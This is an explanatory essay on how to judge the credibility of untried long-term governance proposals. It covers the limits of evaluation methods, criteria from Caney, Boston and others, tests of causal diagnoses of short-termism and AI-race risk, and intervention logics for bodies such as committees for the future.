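# How to assess the credibility of long-term governance proposals when no data exist

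## What it means to judge an untried proposal

A governance proposal is a plan to change the rules, bodies or incentives by which a society or a group of states makes decisions. Many such plans concern dangers that lie well in the future. Proposed measures include a parliamentary committee for people not yet born, a constitutional clause that protects them, and an international agency for a dangerous technology. Most of these measures have never been in force anywhere, at least in the form proposed, so there are no results to examine. Legislators, donors and researchers still have to decide which ones deserve their effort. Judging a measure's effects before anyone has adopted it is an advance assessment, which policy officials call "ex ante".

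Governments routinely assess proposals before trying them. In the UK, *The Green Book 2026* tells officials to weigh a proposal against its own objectives, and an option that fails to deliver them cannot count as value for money. The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes this appraisal as one stage in a cycle that runs from a rationale through objectives, appraisal and monitoring to evaluation and feedback. In ordinary policy, the feedback holds appraisers to account and can improve later forecasts. A few years after a bypass opens, for example, someone checks whether it cut journey times. If a proposal addresses a harm expected in forty years, the appraiser will have retired before anyone can check the forecast.

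*The obligation to long-term governance* (Düvel and Schmidt, 2026) defines long-term problems as very undesirable but avoidable outcomes that people can foresee today and that will appear only or mainly after about twenty years or more. For an outcome to be foreseeable, it is enough that scientists can put a probability on it or that it occurs in a plausible scenario. A long-term risk is the chance of such an outcome. Climate change and antibiotic resistance easily fit the definition of a long-term problem. A catastrophe that could happen at any time, such as nuclear war, fits less well, but a measure against it has to hold for decades, so proving that it works is difficult in the same way.

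A track record consists of observed results from earlier use of the same measure that are good enough to show what difference it made. For example, a committee for the future that has met for twenty years in a country where long-term investment rose has a track record only if someone can show that investment would have risen less without it.

### Why the usual tests fail

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure. Evaluators can never observe it, so the standard methods estimate it. The 2026 edition of the *Magenta Book*, the UK government's central guidance for evaluators, sets out when each method is feasible. Measures against long-term risks fail nearly all of these conditions because their effects build up slowly, the causal path is long, the samples are small, and there is often no equivalent comparison group.

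In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or places get a measure, and the rest are used to estimate what would have happened without it. According to the UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A*, a catalogue of methods, this requires a reasonable sample size, random assignment planned before the measure starts, and confidence that the measure won't affect the control group. There are fewer than two hundred sovereign states to sample from, and it is hard to imagine one accepting a constitution assigned at random. Even if some did, a body that lowered the risk of a pandemic in one country would also lower it in neighbouring countries, so they could not serve as controls.

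A before-and-after comparison has no control group and uses the past as its baseline. The UK government reserves it for local, single-purpose measures in a stable setting, with outcomes due in one to three years and few rival explanations for any change. In a more careful version, interrupted time series analysis, the evaluator assumes that the old trend would have continued without the measure. Nobody could defend that assumption over forty years that include several changes of government, new technologies and perhaps a war.

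Comparison across countries or regions looks more promising because it can work with very few cases. One example in the UK government annex is California's tobacco programme. Researchers built a "synthetic California", a weighted mix of other states whose cigarette sales had tracked California's between 1970 and 1988, and found that real sales then fell faster than the synthetic ones. This method needed comparable annual sales figures for every state, but no country has an annual series of catastrophes avoided. Countries also choose their institutions, and one that sets up a committee for the future probably cared about the future already. Researchers comparing it with less interested neighbours would credit the committee with a difference that the earlier concern may have caused.

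The rarity of catastrophes is a separate problem. Suppose, for illustration, that some kind of global catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, and that a new international agency would halve that chance. The probability of fifty years without a catastrophe is then about 61 per cent without the agency (0.99^50) and about 78 per cent with it (0.995^50). Fifty quiet years are therefore the likelier result in both cases, and are only about 1.3 times as probable if the agency works. Someone who began at even odds between "it halves the risk" and "it does nothing" would be only 56 per cent confident that it works after fifty quiet years. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level would need a little over a hundred worlds with the agency and as many without it, all observed for fifty years. We have only one world to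 observe, and a severe enough catastrophe would leave nobody to record the result.

The UK government points evaluators to theory-based evaluation when they cannot construct a counterfactual. They write down how the measure should lead to the outcome, add rival explanations, and test each link against the available evidence, including published research, expert opinion and models. The method is designed for measures already running, but an assessor can write down the links and do much of the testing before adoption. How well this can be done for the largest risks is disputed. Cremer and Kemp (2022), in *In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk*, argue that existing approaches to studying existential risks, roughly threats to humanity's survival, are not yet fit for purpose and may increase harm.

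### Three situations that people call "no data"

The complaint that there is no data covers three rather different situations, and they leave an assessor with different amounts to work with.

Some measures have never been tried. In *Institutions for Future Generations*, the philosopher Tyler John (2019) collected 33 ideas for making governments serve people in the far future, including Bruce Tonn's Court of Generations. One citizen from each US state would sit with the Supreme Court at least every five years and rule on whether present society was intolerably threatening the liberty of its descendants. The court could not force any programme on anyone. No country has had such a court, so any evidence about it concerns its parts, such as how juries deliberate or how legislatures treat rulings they are free to ignore.

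Other measures are in operation, but their outcome is not yet known. Spent nuclear fuel needs safe storage for tens of thousands of years, and Düvel and Schmidt note that some plans require people to look after it permanently. If an authority has run for thirty years without an incident, we can infer something about its staff and budget, but almost nothing about the year 10,000. Other outcomes will stay unknown because the measure ended too soon. Simon Caney gives two examples in *Political Institutions for the Future*. Israel created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and abolished it in 2006, and the UK's Sustainable Development Commission, founded in 2000, closed in March 2011. Neither lasted long enough for a twenty-year effect to appear, but their early closures are still evidence about whether bodies of this kind survive.

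The remaining case is a measure that someone has tried under different conditions. In Finland, as Caney describes it, the government must issue a Report on the Future about a topic that the prime minister picks, and a parliamentary Committee for the Future studies long-term trends and helps the opposition to reply. Caney proposes a stronger version, in which an independent council identifies the trends, each new government must answer them in a manifesto, and every policy must pass through the committee, which can summon the prime minister. Finnish experience is informative about only part of this proposal, because a committee that examines one report at a time has an easier job than one that examines every policy, and ministers have less reason to resent it.

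Evaluators use the term "external validity" for whether results from one setting hold in another. The UK government describes two ways to establish it. Evaluators can test the measure in many settings, or they can understand how it worked in one and infer whether it would work elsewhere. There are only a handful of parliaments to study, so in practice only the second is possible, and the inference is only as good as the account of how the committee has its effect. A single proposal can also combine all three situations. The reports Caney proposes have a Finnish precedent, their effect on distant outcomes is unknown, and universal scrutiny by the committee goes beyond anything in the Finnish system he describes.

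### Credible, and three things that resemble it

A proposal is credible to the extent that there are good reasons to expect it to do what its author claims, given the people and institutions that would have to carry it out. A credible proposal may still be undesirable. Düvel and Schmidt make a similar distinction, calling long-term governance feasible if there are realistic pathways to its success, and proportionate if its benefits outweigh its burdens and the burdens are not unacceptable in principle. Drastic cuts in greenhouse gases, they write, would easily keep warming below 2 °C but would cause famine and lost mobility. Hardly anyone would want the cuts on those terms. The opposite case is more common, where a declaration of concern for posterity is impossible to object to but changes nothing. The same feature can also make a proposal more credible and less desirable. An institution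 that is hard to alter is more likely to outlast a change of mood among voters, but it also takes choices away from the next generation of voters.

A persuasive proposal is easier to mistake for a credible one when there are no results, because readers have only the argument to judge. In November 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organisation that studies global risks, launched the New Shape Prize, offering $5 million for new models of world cooperation. Kyle Evanoff's *Rise of the Prize*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports 2,702 entries from 122 countries. Evanoff compares it with the Ansari XPRIZE, which promised $10 million to the first private team to build a craft that could carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The XPRIZE winner could be identified by measuring height and time, while the New Shape judges had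 only essays to assess. Evanoff argues that even first-rate judges will make mistakes about unfamiliar and untested ideas, so a contest of this kind can easily reward the wrong ones. He offers no evidence that this one did, and it is hard to see what such evidence would look like, but good writing clearly gave an entry an advantage unrelated to whether its model would work.

"Credible" has a technical sense in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because the party making it would have reason to carry it out, or has given up the chance to do otherwise. Düvel and Schmidt use the old illustration of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. They also cite the former Soviet republics that joined the European Union, which made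 it harder for later governments to undo reforms to the rule of law and the economy. A proposal may well depend on a commitment of this sort, but a state can also bind itself to a useless policy. A proposal for an office that only publishes good forecasts may be credible even though it binds no one.

### The published lists of criteria

Several writers have said what they would look for in a proposal. Caney has four criteria for reforms against short-termism, which means giving near-term benefits more weight in political decisions than is justified. Jonathan Boston, a professor of public policy in New Zealand, offers a procedure, which is to set out the chain of steps by which the reform is supposed to work, find the assumptions behind it, and ask in what circumstances they would hold. John planned to rate his 33 ideas on at least four dimensions. Sam Hilton, who was working on similar reforms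 in the UK, commented on John's post with three criteria of his own. AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017*, an announcement for would-be entrants, lists all seven criteria of the New Shape Prize. The table sorts all of these by whether they concern whether a proposal would work or whether it is right. The last column shows which of them require a causal diagnosis, meaning an account of what produces the problem.

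| List | Would it work? | Would it be right? | Causal diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caney | Effectiveness, against two baselines; political sustainability; political accessibility | Moral legitimacy, in substance and in procedure | Yes, as part of effectiveness |
| Boston | Steps written out; assumptions identified and tested | None | Implied by the chain of steps |
| John | Effect on value in the very long run; political feasibility; risk of capture by other interests; use as a symbol for a wider movement | None as a separate item | No |
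| Hilton | Evidence; effectiveness; implementability | None | No |
| New Shape Prize, in AlphaGamma | Decision-making capacity; means to implement decisions; sufficient resources; general security; flexibility; answerability for performance | Core values; equitable financing; checks on abuse of power | No |

Every scorecard includes effectiveness, but only Caney explains what to compare it with. His non-implementation baseline is the state of affairs without the reform, so a measure that reduces short-termism without ending it still counts as a success. His comparative baseline is the other reforms people could adopt instead, and it matters when there isn't enough money, energy or political opportunity for all of them. For an untried measure, both comparisons are between hypothetical situations, but the comparative one is often easier. For example, an assessor who has no idea how much any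 advisory committee achieves may still have good reason to think that a committee with the power to summon ministers will achieve at least as much as an otherwise identical one without it.

Caney's other two practical criteria are political accessibility and political sustainability. Accessibility is whether a society can get from the present situation to the reform, and how likely it is to do so. Sustainability is the reform's tendency to stay in operation, which depends on how hard it is to abolish, whether its funding is secure and whether it creates its own supporters. He adds that durability is a merit only in a measure that is already effective and legitimate. The two criteria can conflict. Article 5 of the US Constitution makes amendments very hard to undo and, for the same reason, very hard to pass. Caney argues at length that his own package would be effective, but he hardly applies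 these two criteria to it. He calls its accessibility clear in a single sentence. On sustainability, he sees no reason to think the package easier to abolish than any other, though he mentioned the closures in Israel and the UK a few pages earlier.

Hilton's main addition is a graded criterion for evidence. A proposal gets the top grade if it is already working in many places, a middle grade if it has laboratory or academic support, and a low grade if there is no evidence yet but could be. John agreed to add the criterion, which Max Stauffer had also recommended to him. He also widened "political feasibility" to "overall implementability", since a reform can win a vote and still fail because officials get the details wrong. John was less willing to drop the question about symbols, which Hilton wanted to remove because almost any reform can become a symbol with the right packaging. The evidence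 criterion is sensible, but it does little to distinguish between untried proposals. By definition none of them can get the top grade, so only two grades are left to cover everything from a small change in a working committee to a fourth branch of government.

Hilton also asked John what he meant by "long-term". Hilton said that in UK policy it can mean anything beyond the three to five years that a government expects to last, and John accepted this as about right for choosing which institutions to include. That threshold is much shorter than twenty years or more. Some of the ordinary tests are possible on the shorter horizon, so an assessor who finds "good evidence" for a long-term policy should check which horizon the evidence covers.

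The New Shape criteria are the most detailed on the design of institutions but require the least explanation of why existing ones fail. Entrants had up to 2,750 words to provide "convincing arguments" that their model met each criterion, and the model had to be acceptable to major states within the foreseeable future. But several criteria describe results that everybody wants, such as that the model "must guarantee international security" and include means to ensure that decisions take effect. No entrant had to explain why existing institutions fail to do these things. The Global Challenges Foundation (2016) launched the contest on the premise that a system dating from after the Second World War could no longer deal with risks that cross borders. That premise may be right, but the remedy depends on the cause. A better design may help if the system is badly designed, but if it is slow because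 powerful states do not want to be bound, those states will resist a new design too. The Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists three winning entries from 2018, among them a plan for AI-supported deliberation from the bottom up and another for "helping the UN to do itself out of a job". Which of them deserved its prize money depends a good deal on which diagnosis is correct.

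Whether a proposal would work depends partly on moral questions, because a measure is effective only relative to a goal, and the goal contains a moral judgement. Caney assumes that opportunities for a good life should be roughly equal over time. Someone who thinks that each generation need only leave the next one enough would find less short-termism to correct, and would see less benefit in the same reform. Fairness also affects the chances of adoption. For Düvel and Schmidt, political feasibility depends on whether enough people support the effort or at least tolerate it, and people are presumably slower to tolerate what seems unjust to them. But that is a prediction about behaviour, and its truth does not depend on what justice requires. Once an author has stated the aim, an assessor can ask whether the measure would achieve it and leave open whether anyone ought to want it. Caney starts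 with the causes of the problem, which the prize rules did not, much as an economist would want to know what was driving inflation before recommending a remedy.

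## Is the cause of the problem correctly identified?

Caney's case for beginning with causes comes down to a short argument.

Premise 1: A measure is effective only if the problem is smaller with it than it would be without it.

Premise 2: The problem gets smaller only if the measure changes one of its causes, or changes what that cause leads to.

Premise 3: Whether a measure does either depends on what the causes in fact are.

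Someone who does not know what causes a problem, and has no results to go by, has no grounds for expecting a proposed measure to work.

Supporters of an untried court or committee need a correct diagnosis of the problem it is meant to solve, because they have no track record to point to. A good track record can make a diagnosis unnecessary. People took aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they were right to take it because they could feel that it worked.

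Premise 2 is broader than it may look. Caney describes three ways in which a remedy can respond to a driver (a cause named in the diagnosis). It can reduce the driver, as good forecasts reduce ignorance. It can prevent the driver from influencing decisions. For example, a constitutional right doesn't make politicians less selfish, but it may stop selfishness from deciding a vote. Or it can use the driver, for example by making politicians who hate to look unprepared defend their long-term plans in public. The third approach requires the most exact knowledge of the driver, since a public defence achieves nothing if politicians don't care how they look on long-term issues.

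### Fourteen drivers of short-termism

Caney uses "harmful short-termism" for two problems. The first is that people make themselves worse off later. His example is Hurricane Katrina. Citizens paid fifteen times more for work after the disaster than preparation would have cost, according to research by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra. The second is that one generation breaks its duties to the next. Selfishness towards the unborn could explain the second problem but hardly the first, because many of the people who saved on preparation also paid for the repairs. An assessor therefore has to know which problem a proposal is meant to solve before asking about its cause.

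Caney lists fourteen drivers of short-termism. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill divide its causes into three types. Epistemic causes are gaps in knowledge that mislead even people who care about the future. Motivational causes lead even well-informed people to give the future too little weight. Institutional causes deprive informed and willing people of the means to act, or make them less informed or less willing. The table combines the two accounts. John and MacAskill discuss eleven of Caney's drivers, and the other three (creeping problems, identifiable victims and temptation) are placed where they seem to fit the definitions.

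| Type | Caney's drivers | Further causes in John and MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Ignorance of long-term trends; problems that creep up too slowly to notice; weak reactions to risks known only from statistics; overconfidence | A habit of repeating what worked in the recent past |
| Motivational | More concern for identifiable victims than for unknown ones; neglect of what is out of sight; self-interest; temptation; procrastination | Impatience as such; loyalty to friends, family and community |
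| Institutional | Dependence on votes; dependence on firms with short horizons; round-the-clock news; short audit periods; short-term performance indicators | Polarisation; huge bills that nobody can discuss in full; governments' inability to bind their successors; weak institutions |

The types help to rule out some causes. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, quotes Álvaro Nadal, a former head of Spain's budget office, who defended cuts in research by saying that research was not profitable in the short term. Nadal evidently knew that research pays off later, so a better forecast would probably not have changed his mind. But the boundaries between the types are less clear than the definitions suggest. Elections, for example, are an institution, but they affect policy mostly by changing what politicians want.

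The two accounts also disagree about impatience. Caney assumes that preferring benefits merely because they come sooner results from some of the other drivers he identifies. John and MacAskill treat this preference as an important cause in its own right and report broad agreement that political actors have it. Making the future more vivid to voters should also make them less impatient if Caney is right, but it may inform them without reducing their impatience if impatience is a separate cause.

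A list like this does not show how much each driver contributes to the problem, so it is not yet a diagnosis. Caney asks that a proposal "credibly respond in some way" to the drivers, but there are fourteen, and almost any reform responds to one of them. A reform could meet this requirement by removing a driver responsible for a fiftieth of the problem, which would change very little.

### Tests that need no outcome data

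The remedy may be new, but the problem usually isn't, so an assessor can check a diagnosis against the problem's history.

One check is whether the supposed cause varies with the problem. González-Ricoy applies this check to the view, held by many scholars and citizens, that elections cause short-termism. Democracies differ widely in how much public debt they build up, how much they invest in education and how well they preserve their forests. Since all of them hold elections, he argues, elections cannot explain these differences. He would rather ask what makes some democracies less short-sighted than others, and cites research on proportional electoral rules, open government, capable institutions and low corruption. Each of these suggests a different reform, none of which involves a new body for future generations.

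Elections may still explain why democracies in general are more short-sighted than they should be, even if they don't explain why a particular democracy failed to plan ahead. That general claim is hard to test because countries whose leaders face no elections also differ from democracies in many other ways. But electoral terms vary in length, so an assessor could at least check whether governments with longer terms borrow less.

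A cause also has to come before its effect. Round-the-clock television news began in 1980, but politicians were putting off expensive decisions long before that. In the 1850s British politicians argued for years about how to keep London's sewage out of the Thames and who should pay. Parliament passed the necessary law only in the hot summer of 1858, within weeks of the smell becoming unbearable in its own building. The news cycle may make delay worse, but it can't have started it. The test is harder to apply when people act on expectations. A state may arm against a rival that has not yet built any weapons, in which case the state's belief about the rival, rather than the rival's weapons, has to come before the arming.

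An assessor can also ask whether the problem would remain if the supposed cause disappeared. Nobody can abolish elections to find out, but some politicians already face less electoral pressure. Caney notes that those who are standing down have no next election to win. If they support long-term measures no more often than their colleagues, electoral pressure is probably not the main cause, though they may also be protecting their party. This test can miss a real cause when a problem has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a minister neglects flood defences both because voters won't reward the spending and because the finance ministry considers only the next five years. Without elections, the minister would still neglect them. Electoral pressure would be a real cause, but removing it alone would not solve the problem, and the assessor has to judge whether the remedy would work. John and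 MacAskill conclude that short-termism has many causes and needs a variety of reforms. They may well be right, but that would make it harder to believe that any single reform would work.

The most demanding test, and I think the most useful, is to compare the diagnosis with a rival one. Suppose voters reject a tax that would pay for schools over twenty years. They may be impatient, or they may not trust later governments to spend the money as promised, a possibility John and MacAskill describe. The vote fits both explanations equally well, so an assessor needs a case in which impatient and mistrustful voters would behave differently. If a law locked the money in a fund that later governments could not touch, mistrustful voters should change their minds, while impatient voters should still reject the tax. Anyone who proposes such a fund is therefore assuming that mistrust is the cause, even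 if they don't state it.

### Two diagnoses of AI risk

These tests are harder to apply to AI, because the worst outcomes people fear have not happened. An assessor can check a diagnosis only against what leads up to those outcomes, such as how developers behave and how quickly organisations change.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, diagnoses a coordination failure, in which each competitor does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. The analysis concerns systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence. A problem of this kind meets five conditions:

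1. Several independent actors make the decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and pressing ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
3. Pressing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if all pressed ahead.
5. Something stands in the way of enforcing an agreement, such as the absence of a world authority or the difficulty of checking what others are doing.

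The mathematical argument uses the third and fourth conditions. Let C be restraint, D pressing ahead, U_i the payoff to actor i, and s₋ᵢ the choices of everyone else. Condition 3 is U_i(D, s₋ᵢ) > U_i(C, s₋ᵢ) for every possible s₋ᵢ, and condition 4 is U_i(all C) > U_i(all D) for every actor. If both hold and the actors choose only once, there is exactly one equilibrium (a situation in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice), and in it everyone presses ahead.

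Dasdan proves this result but only argues that AI developers meet the two conditions, and acknowledges the difference. A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both press ahead, while a laboratory that presses ahead alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each then does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the 4 were a 2, a laboratory that trusted its rival to hold back would prefer to hold back too, and only mistrust would keep the race going. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Dasdan accepts that the AI race may be one, and cites a model by Abraham and colleagues in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma for only part of the range of values. In an assurance game, it may be enough for each laboratory to see that the other has stopped, whereas in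 a prisoner's dilemma a laboratory that saw this would still gain by pressing ahead.

Restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if the same actors face the choice repeatedly. Dasdan considers an arrangement in which everyone holds back until a breach is detected and then races permanently. It is self-enforcing exactly when (1 − δ)G ≤ δψv for every actor, where G is the one-time gain from cheating, v is the advantage of universal restraint over a universal race, δ is the weight an actor gives to the next round relative to this one, and ψ is the chance of detection. In the first example, G is 1 and v is 2, so a one-in-eight chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if δ is 0.8, but the chance must be one in two if δ is 0.5. In theory, this is a good case for better verification. But no one has measured δ and ψ for AI developers, and the formula ignores false alarms. It also assumes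 that there will be later rounds, which a laboratory that expects one decisive victory may not believe.

Condition 4 has its own weakness, because a laboratory that expects to win the race may prefer racing to shared restraint. Dasdan answers that an uncontrollable system would also endanger the winner, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that a lead may not last. This answer holds only if catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh the prize, and if developers take this into account. Dasdan calls the second assumption more tenuous and does not estimate probabilities for the first.

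Someone who accepts this diagnosis will look for remedies that change the incentives or make an agreement enforceable. Dasdan discusses tracking the specialised chips and data centres that large AI systems need, merging development into one international project, and a "windfall clause" under which developers promise in advance to share profits above 1 per cent of world output. Each faces serious obstacles. For instance, more efficient algorithms can do the same work on less hardware, which weakens any control based on chips.

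Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more concerned with what happens after developers have built a system. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI will. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In the 2026 essay's medical example, optimists predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the bottleneck, but want to know whether computer simulation and better regulation could ease it.

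On this diagnosis, the main remedies are institutional reform and resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is only one of several defences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) applies resilience to critical infrastructure in the United States and finds that AI adoption there is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks.

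The table compares the remedies. Where the two works do not discuss a remedy, the entry is what follows from the diagnosis.

| Remedy | If competitors cannot coordinate (Dasdan) | If society adapts too slowly (Kapoor and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified limits on AI development | Central, but hard to enforce | Buys time; institutions still have to change |
| Sharing exceptional profits | Weakens the motive to win | Little effect |
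| Alignment research | Makes a race less dangerous without ending it | One defence among several |
| Reform of regulators and other institutions | Little effect on the race unless it reaches developers | Central |
| Resilience | Limits some of the damage | Central, and the most neglected defence |

The removal test shows how far the two diagnoses are rivals. If there were only one developer, the race would be over, but hospitals and power companies could still adopt AI faster than they learn to use it safely. If the race continued, good adaptation by every institution would not help much against a system that a hurried laboratory built and nobody could control. Each diagnosis seems to pass the test for one kind of harm and fail it for the other. The disagreement is about whether a catastrophe could come directly from development, before the slower parts of society can limit it. Dasdan assumes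 that it could. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. If AI cannot yet do research of that kind, explosive self-improvement is less close than it would otherwise appear. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which is sensible because the result could change quickly.

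Developers' behaviour so far is weaker evidence of the cause than people on either side tend to suppose. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and no pause followed. This fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it fits an assurance game equally well, because no developer could be sure that the others would stop. It also fits the possibility that the people in charge did not think the danger serious enough. The remedy would be penalties in the first case, verification in the second and better evidence of danger in the third. To tell them apart, we would need to see what a developer does when it can be sure that its rivals have stopped, and so far there is no such case.

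*The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argues that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, and that society has lost its ability to absorb the resulting shocks consistently. The second claim is about history, so the check on timing applies. Its supporters would have to identify a period when societies absorbed comparable shocks better, and show what changed before things got worse.

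### Diagnoses as political claims

The diagnosis people accept affects who has to act and who has to pay. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that political actors compete to have their own account of a problem accepted, because a successful account can assign blame and give somebody the authority to fix the problem. She distinguished four kinds of causal story. In an accidental story, nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm; *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter based on her scheme, gives the example of companies that chose higher profits over controlling their pollution. In a mechanical story, a machine, or people acting like one, carries out a harmful design. In an inadvertent story, the harm is a side effect of something people did deliberately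 for another reason, as when doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat their patients and resistance spreads.

People can change how they classify the cause of an event. For example, they might call a flood an accident until someone finds that the council allowed houses to be built on the flood plain.

The coordination diagnosis treats AI risk as largely unintended. Dasdan writes that the actors "are not making mistakes" and are constrained by the logic of their own survival. This view is convenient for the head of an AI company, who can present the race as something that only governments can stop. The bottleneck diagnosis makes experts on institutions important, and Kapoor and colleagues published it while announcing a new organisation, STABL, that will study those bottlenecks. Such interests are a reason to look for rival diagnoses that an author had less incentive to find, but they don't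 make either diagnosis false.

Interests can also affect which harms get a diagnosis at all. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, point out that diffuse harms rarely produce the organised parties and identifiable culprits on which Stone's account depends. They propose an "agent test", in which a reader notes whom a policy's causal story identifies before anyone writes a remedy: a responsible institution, a deliberate wrongdoer, a regulated party or an affected person. They studied 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states, and examined North Carolina most closely. Its enacted and proposed enforcement provisions targeted offenders, creators and developers, while only recommendations, scheduled for 2026 and 2027, addressed harms from the state's own AI systems. Gaikwad and colleagues attribute this gap partly to divided authority and limited capacity, and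 are cautious about concluding that the state preferred to blame others.

### When the wrong diagnosis works

The history of London's sewers looks like a serious objection to Caney's approach. In the 1840s the English reformer Edwin Chadwick campaigned for drains and sewers because he believed that disease came from miasma, the foul air given off by filth and rotting matter. He was wrong about cholera, which people catch mainly by swallowing water or food contaminated with bacteria from human waste, but the cities did need sewers. Parliament paid for London's in 1858 because of the smell, and they also carried away the waste that spread cholera. When the disease returned in 1866, it killed mostly in the East End, which the new system did not yet fully serve. An assessor who had insisted on a correct diagnosis would have held up the sewers, even though they were the right remedy.

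The miasma theory would even have passed some of the tests. After the epidemic of 1848–49, the statistician William Farr found that the cholera death rate was lower in London districts that stood higher above the Thames. Either bad air collecting near the river or dirtier drinking water there could explain this pattern. The physician John Snow found a case that could distinguish between the two explanations. In 1854, two companies supplied water to houses in the same South London streets, so neighbours breathed the same air but could be drinking different water. One company drew its water from a sewage-filled stretch of the Thames, the other from further upstream. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, cholera killed 315 people for every 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 for every 10,000 supplied by the second.

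So a proposal can succeed even if its diagnosis is wrong, but an assessor needs grounds for confidence beforehand, and luck provides none. The reformers were lucky that the smell and the bacteria came from the same place. Where a measure removed the smell but not the bacteria, their theory badly misled them. In the late 1840s London's sewer commissioners, Chadwick prominent among them, had the sewers flushed into the Thames to rid houses of foul air, although several companies took drinking water from the river. This probably made the epidemic of 1848–49 worse. An assessor relying on the miasma theory alone would have approved both schemes.

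The reformers did not succeed by luck alone, however. They had seen that disease was more common in filthy districts than in clean ones, a pattern that was real whatever its cause. It gave them some reason to expect thorough cleaning to help, but no guidance on where to put the sewage. Similarly, a rough diagnosis can support a remedy that would work under every explanation that is still plausible. An assessor who cannot tell whether a country neglects its schools out of impatience or mistrust should put less trust in a locked fund, which addresses only mistrust, than in a measure that would help in either case.

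## Does the proposal say how the remedy would work?

Even if mistrust is the reason voters reject the tax for schools, the locked fund could fail. For it to work, voters have to hear about the lock, believe that later governments could not break it, and care enough about schools to change their vote. These steps are part of the fund's mechanism, the sequence by which a remedy is supposed to change a driver and, through it, the outcome. Many proposals describe only the remedy and the outcome, such as a new committee and better policy, and leave readers to work out the steps between them.

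### Writing out the chain

Boston's name for the written-out chain of steps and assumptions is an "intervention logic", and he worked through four examples. One is an advisory body on long-term issues, such as a parliamentary committee for the future. Good analysis should improve public debate, and ministers who neglect the long term should then find this harder to defend. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

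1. The body has enough money and staff.
2. Its analyses are rigorous and have clear implications for policy.
3. Its reports attract attention from politicians and the public, and persuade them.
4. Governments change policy in response.

An assessor can check each of these steps separately. The founding law shows whether the budget is secure. The rules for appointing members give some idea of how good the analysis will be, and press coverage of similar reports gives some idea of how much attention to expect. The last step, from a persuasive report to a new policy, needs the most justification. A minister has to expect trouble from ignoring the report, the finance ministry has to find the money, and the plan has to survive until it becomes law. A proposal that doesn't explain how these things would happen leaves out the part that readers have most reason to doubt.

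Experience supports that doubt. Boston notes that governments have created many bodies of this kind, but many did not survive and few seem to have had much lasting influence. This suggests that the problem is in the later steps rather than a shortage of good reports, though the evidence falls short of a track record.

A natural fix is to require the government to respond. In another of Boston's examples, an independent agency regularly reports on whether public finances are sustainable, and the government must respond within a set time. He lists the same four assumptions for it, including the one about changing policy, and finds little evidence so far of a major effect. A government can meet the duty to respond by acknowledging the report without changing any policy.

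A constitutional clause meant to protect future generations fails at a different step. For it to work, the country must be able to amend its constitution, and courts must be able to apply the clause. Relevant cases must then reach the courts, judges must be willing to overrule the legislature, and the government must obey. Boston reports that few relevant cases have come to court in countries that have such a clause. If that is why these clauses fail, stronger wording would achieve little, and giving an official the right to bring cases might achieve more.

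Boston's remaining example, a set of rules requiring a country to maintain its total stock of natural capital, such as forests, soils and fisheries, had no track record when he published it in 2014. An assessor can still use the chain, which depends, among other things, on information about the stocks being available, local decisions not undermining the national goal, and the rules having few exceptions. The text of a proposal shows how many exceptions it allows, and a country's statistical office can say which stocks it measures. Boston warns that his summaries are too general to settle whether any of the four measures is feasible or worth its cost, since that depends on the exact design and the country.

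### What the remedy acts on

Boston sorts intervention logics by what they change for decision-makers. A reform can change their motives, so that they want good long-term results. It can improve their capacity to make and carry out farsighted decisions, for example with better information. It can also change the formal constraints on them, such as constitutional or procedural rules, or the political incentives they face, such as what voters will punish. He expects farsighted decisions to be more likely when most or all of these work together, though he doesn't think the absence of one always prevents such decisions. The literature had not established which of these approaches works best, or where.

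Similarly, Caney uses a figure to match nine of his fourteen drivers of short-termism to the parts of his package that address them. The table lists his matches, and the last column applies Boston's categories to them.

| Part of Caney's package | Drivers it responds to | Boston's category |
|---|---|---|
| Government manifesto for the future, parliamentary committee, and a regular day of debate | Neglect of what is out of sight; temptation; overconfidence; self-interest; procrastination | Constraints (new procedures), and through them incentives |
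| Independent council that reports on long-term trends | Ignorance of trends; problems that creep up slowly | Capacity |
| Long-term performance indicators and longer evaluation periods | Short audit periods; short-term indicators | Incentives |

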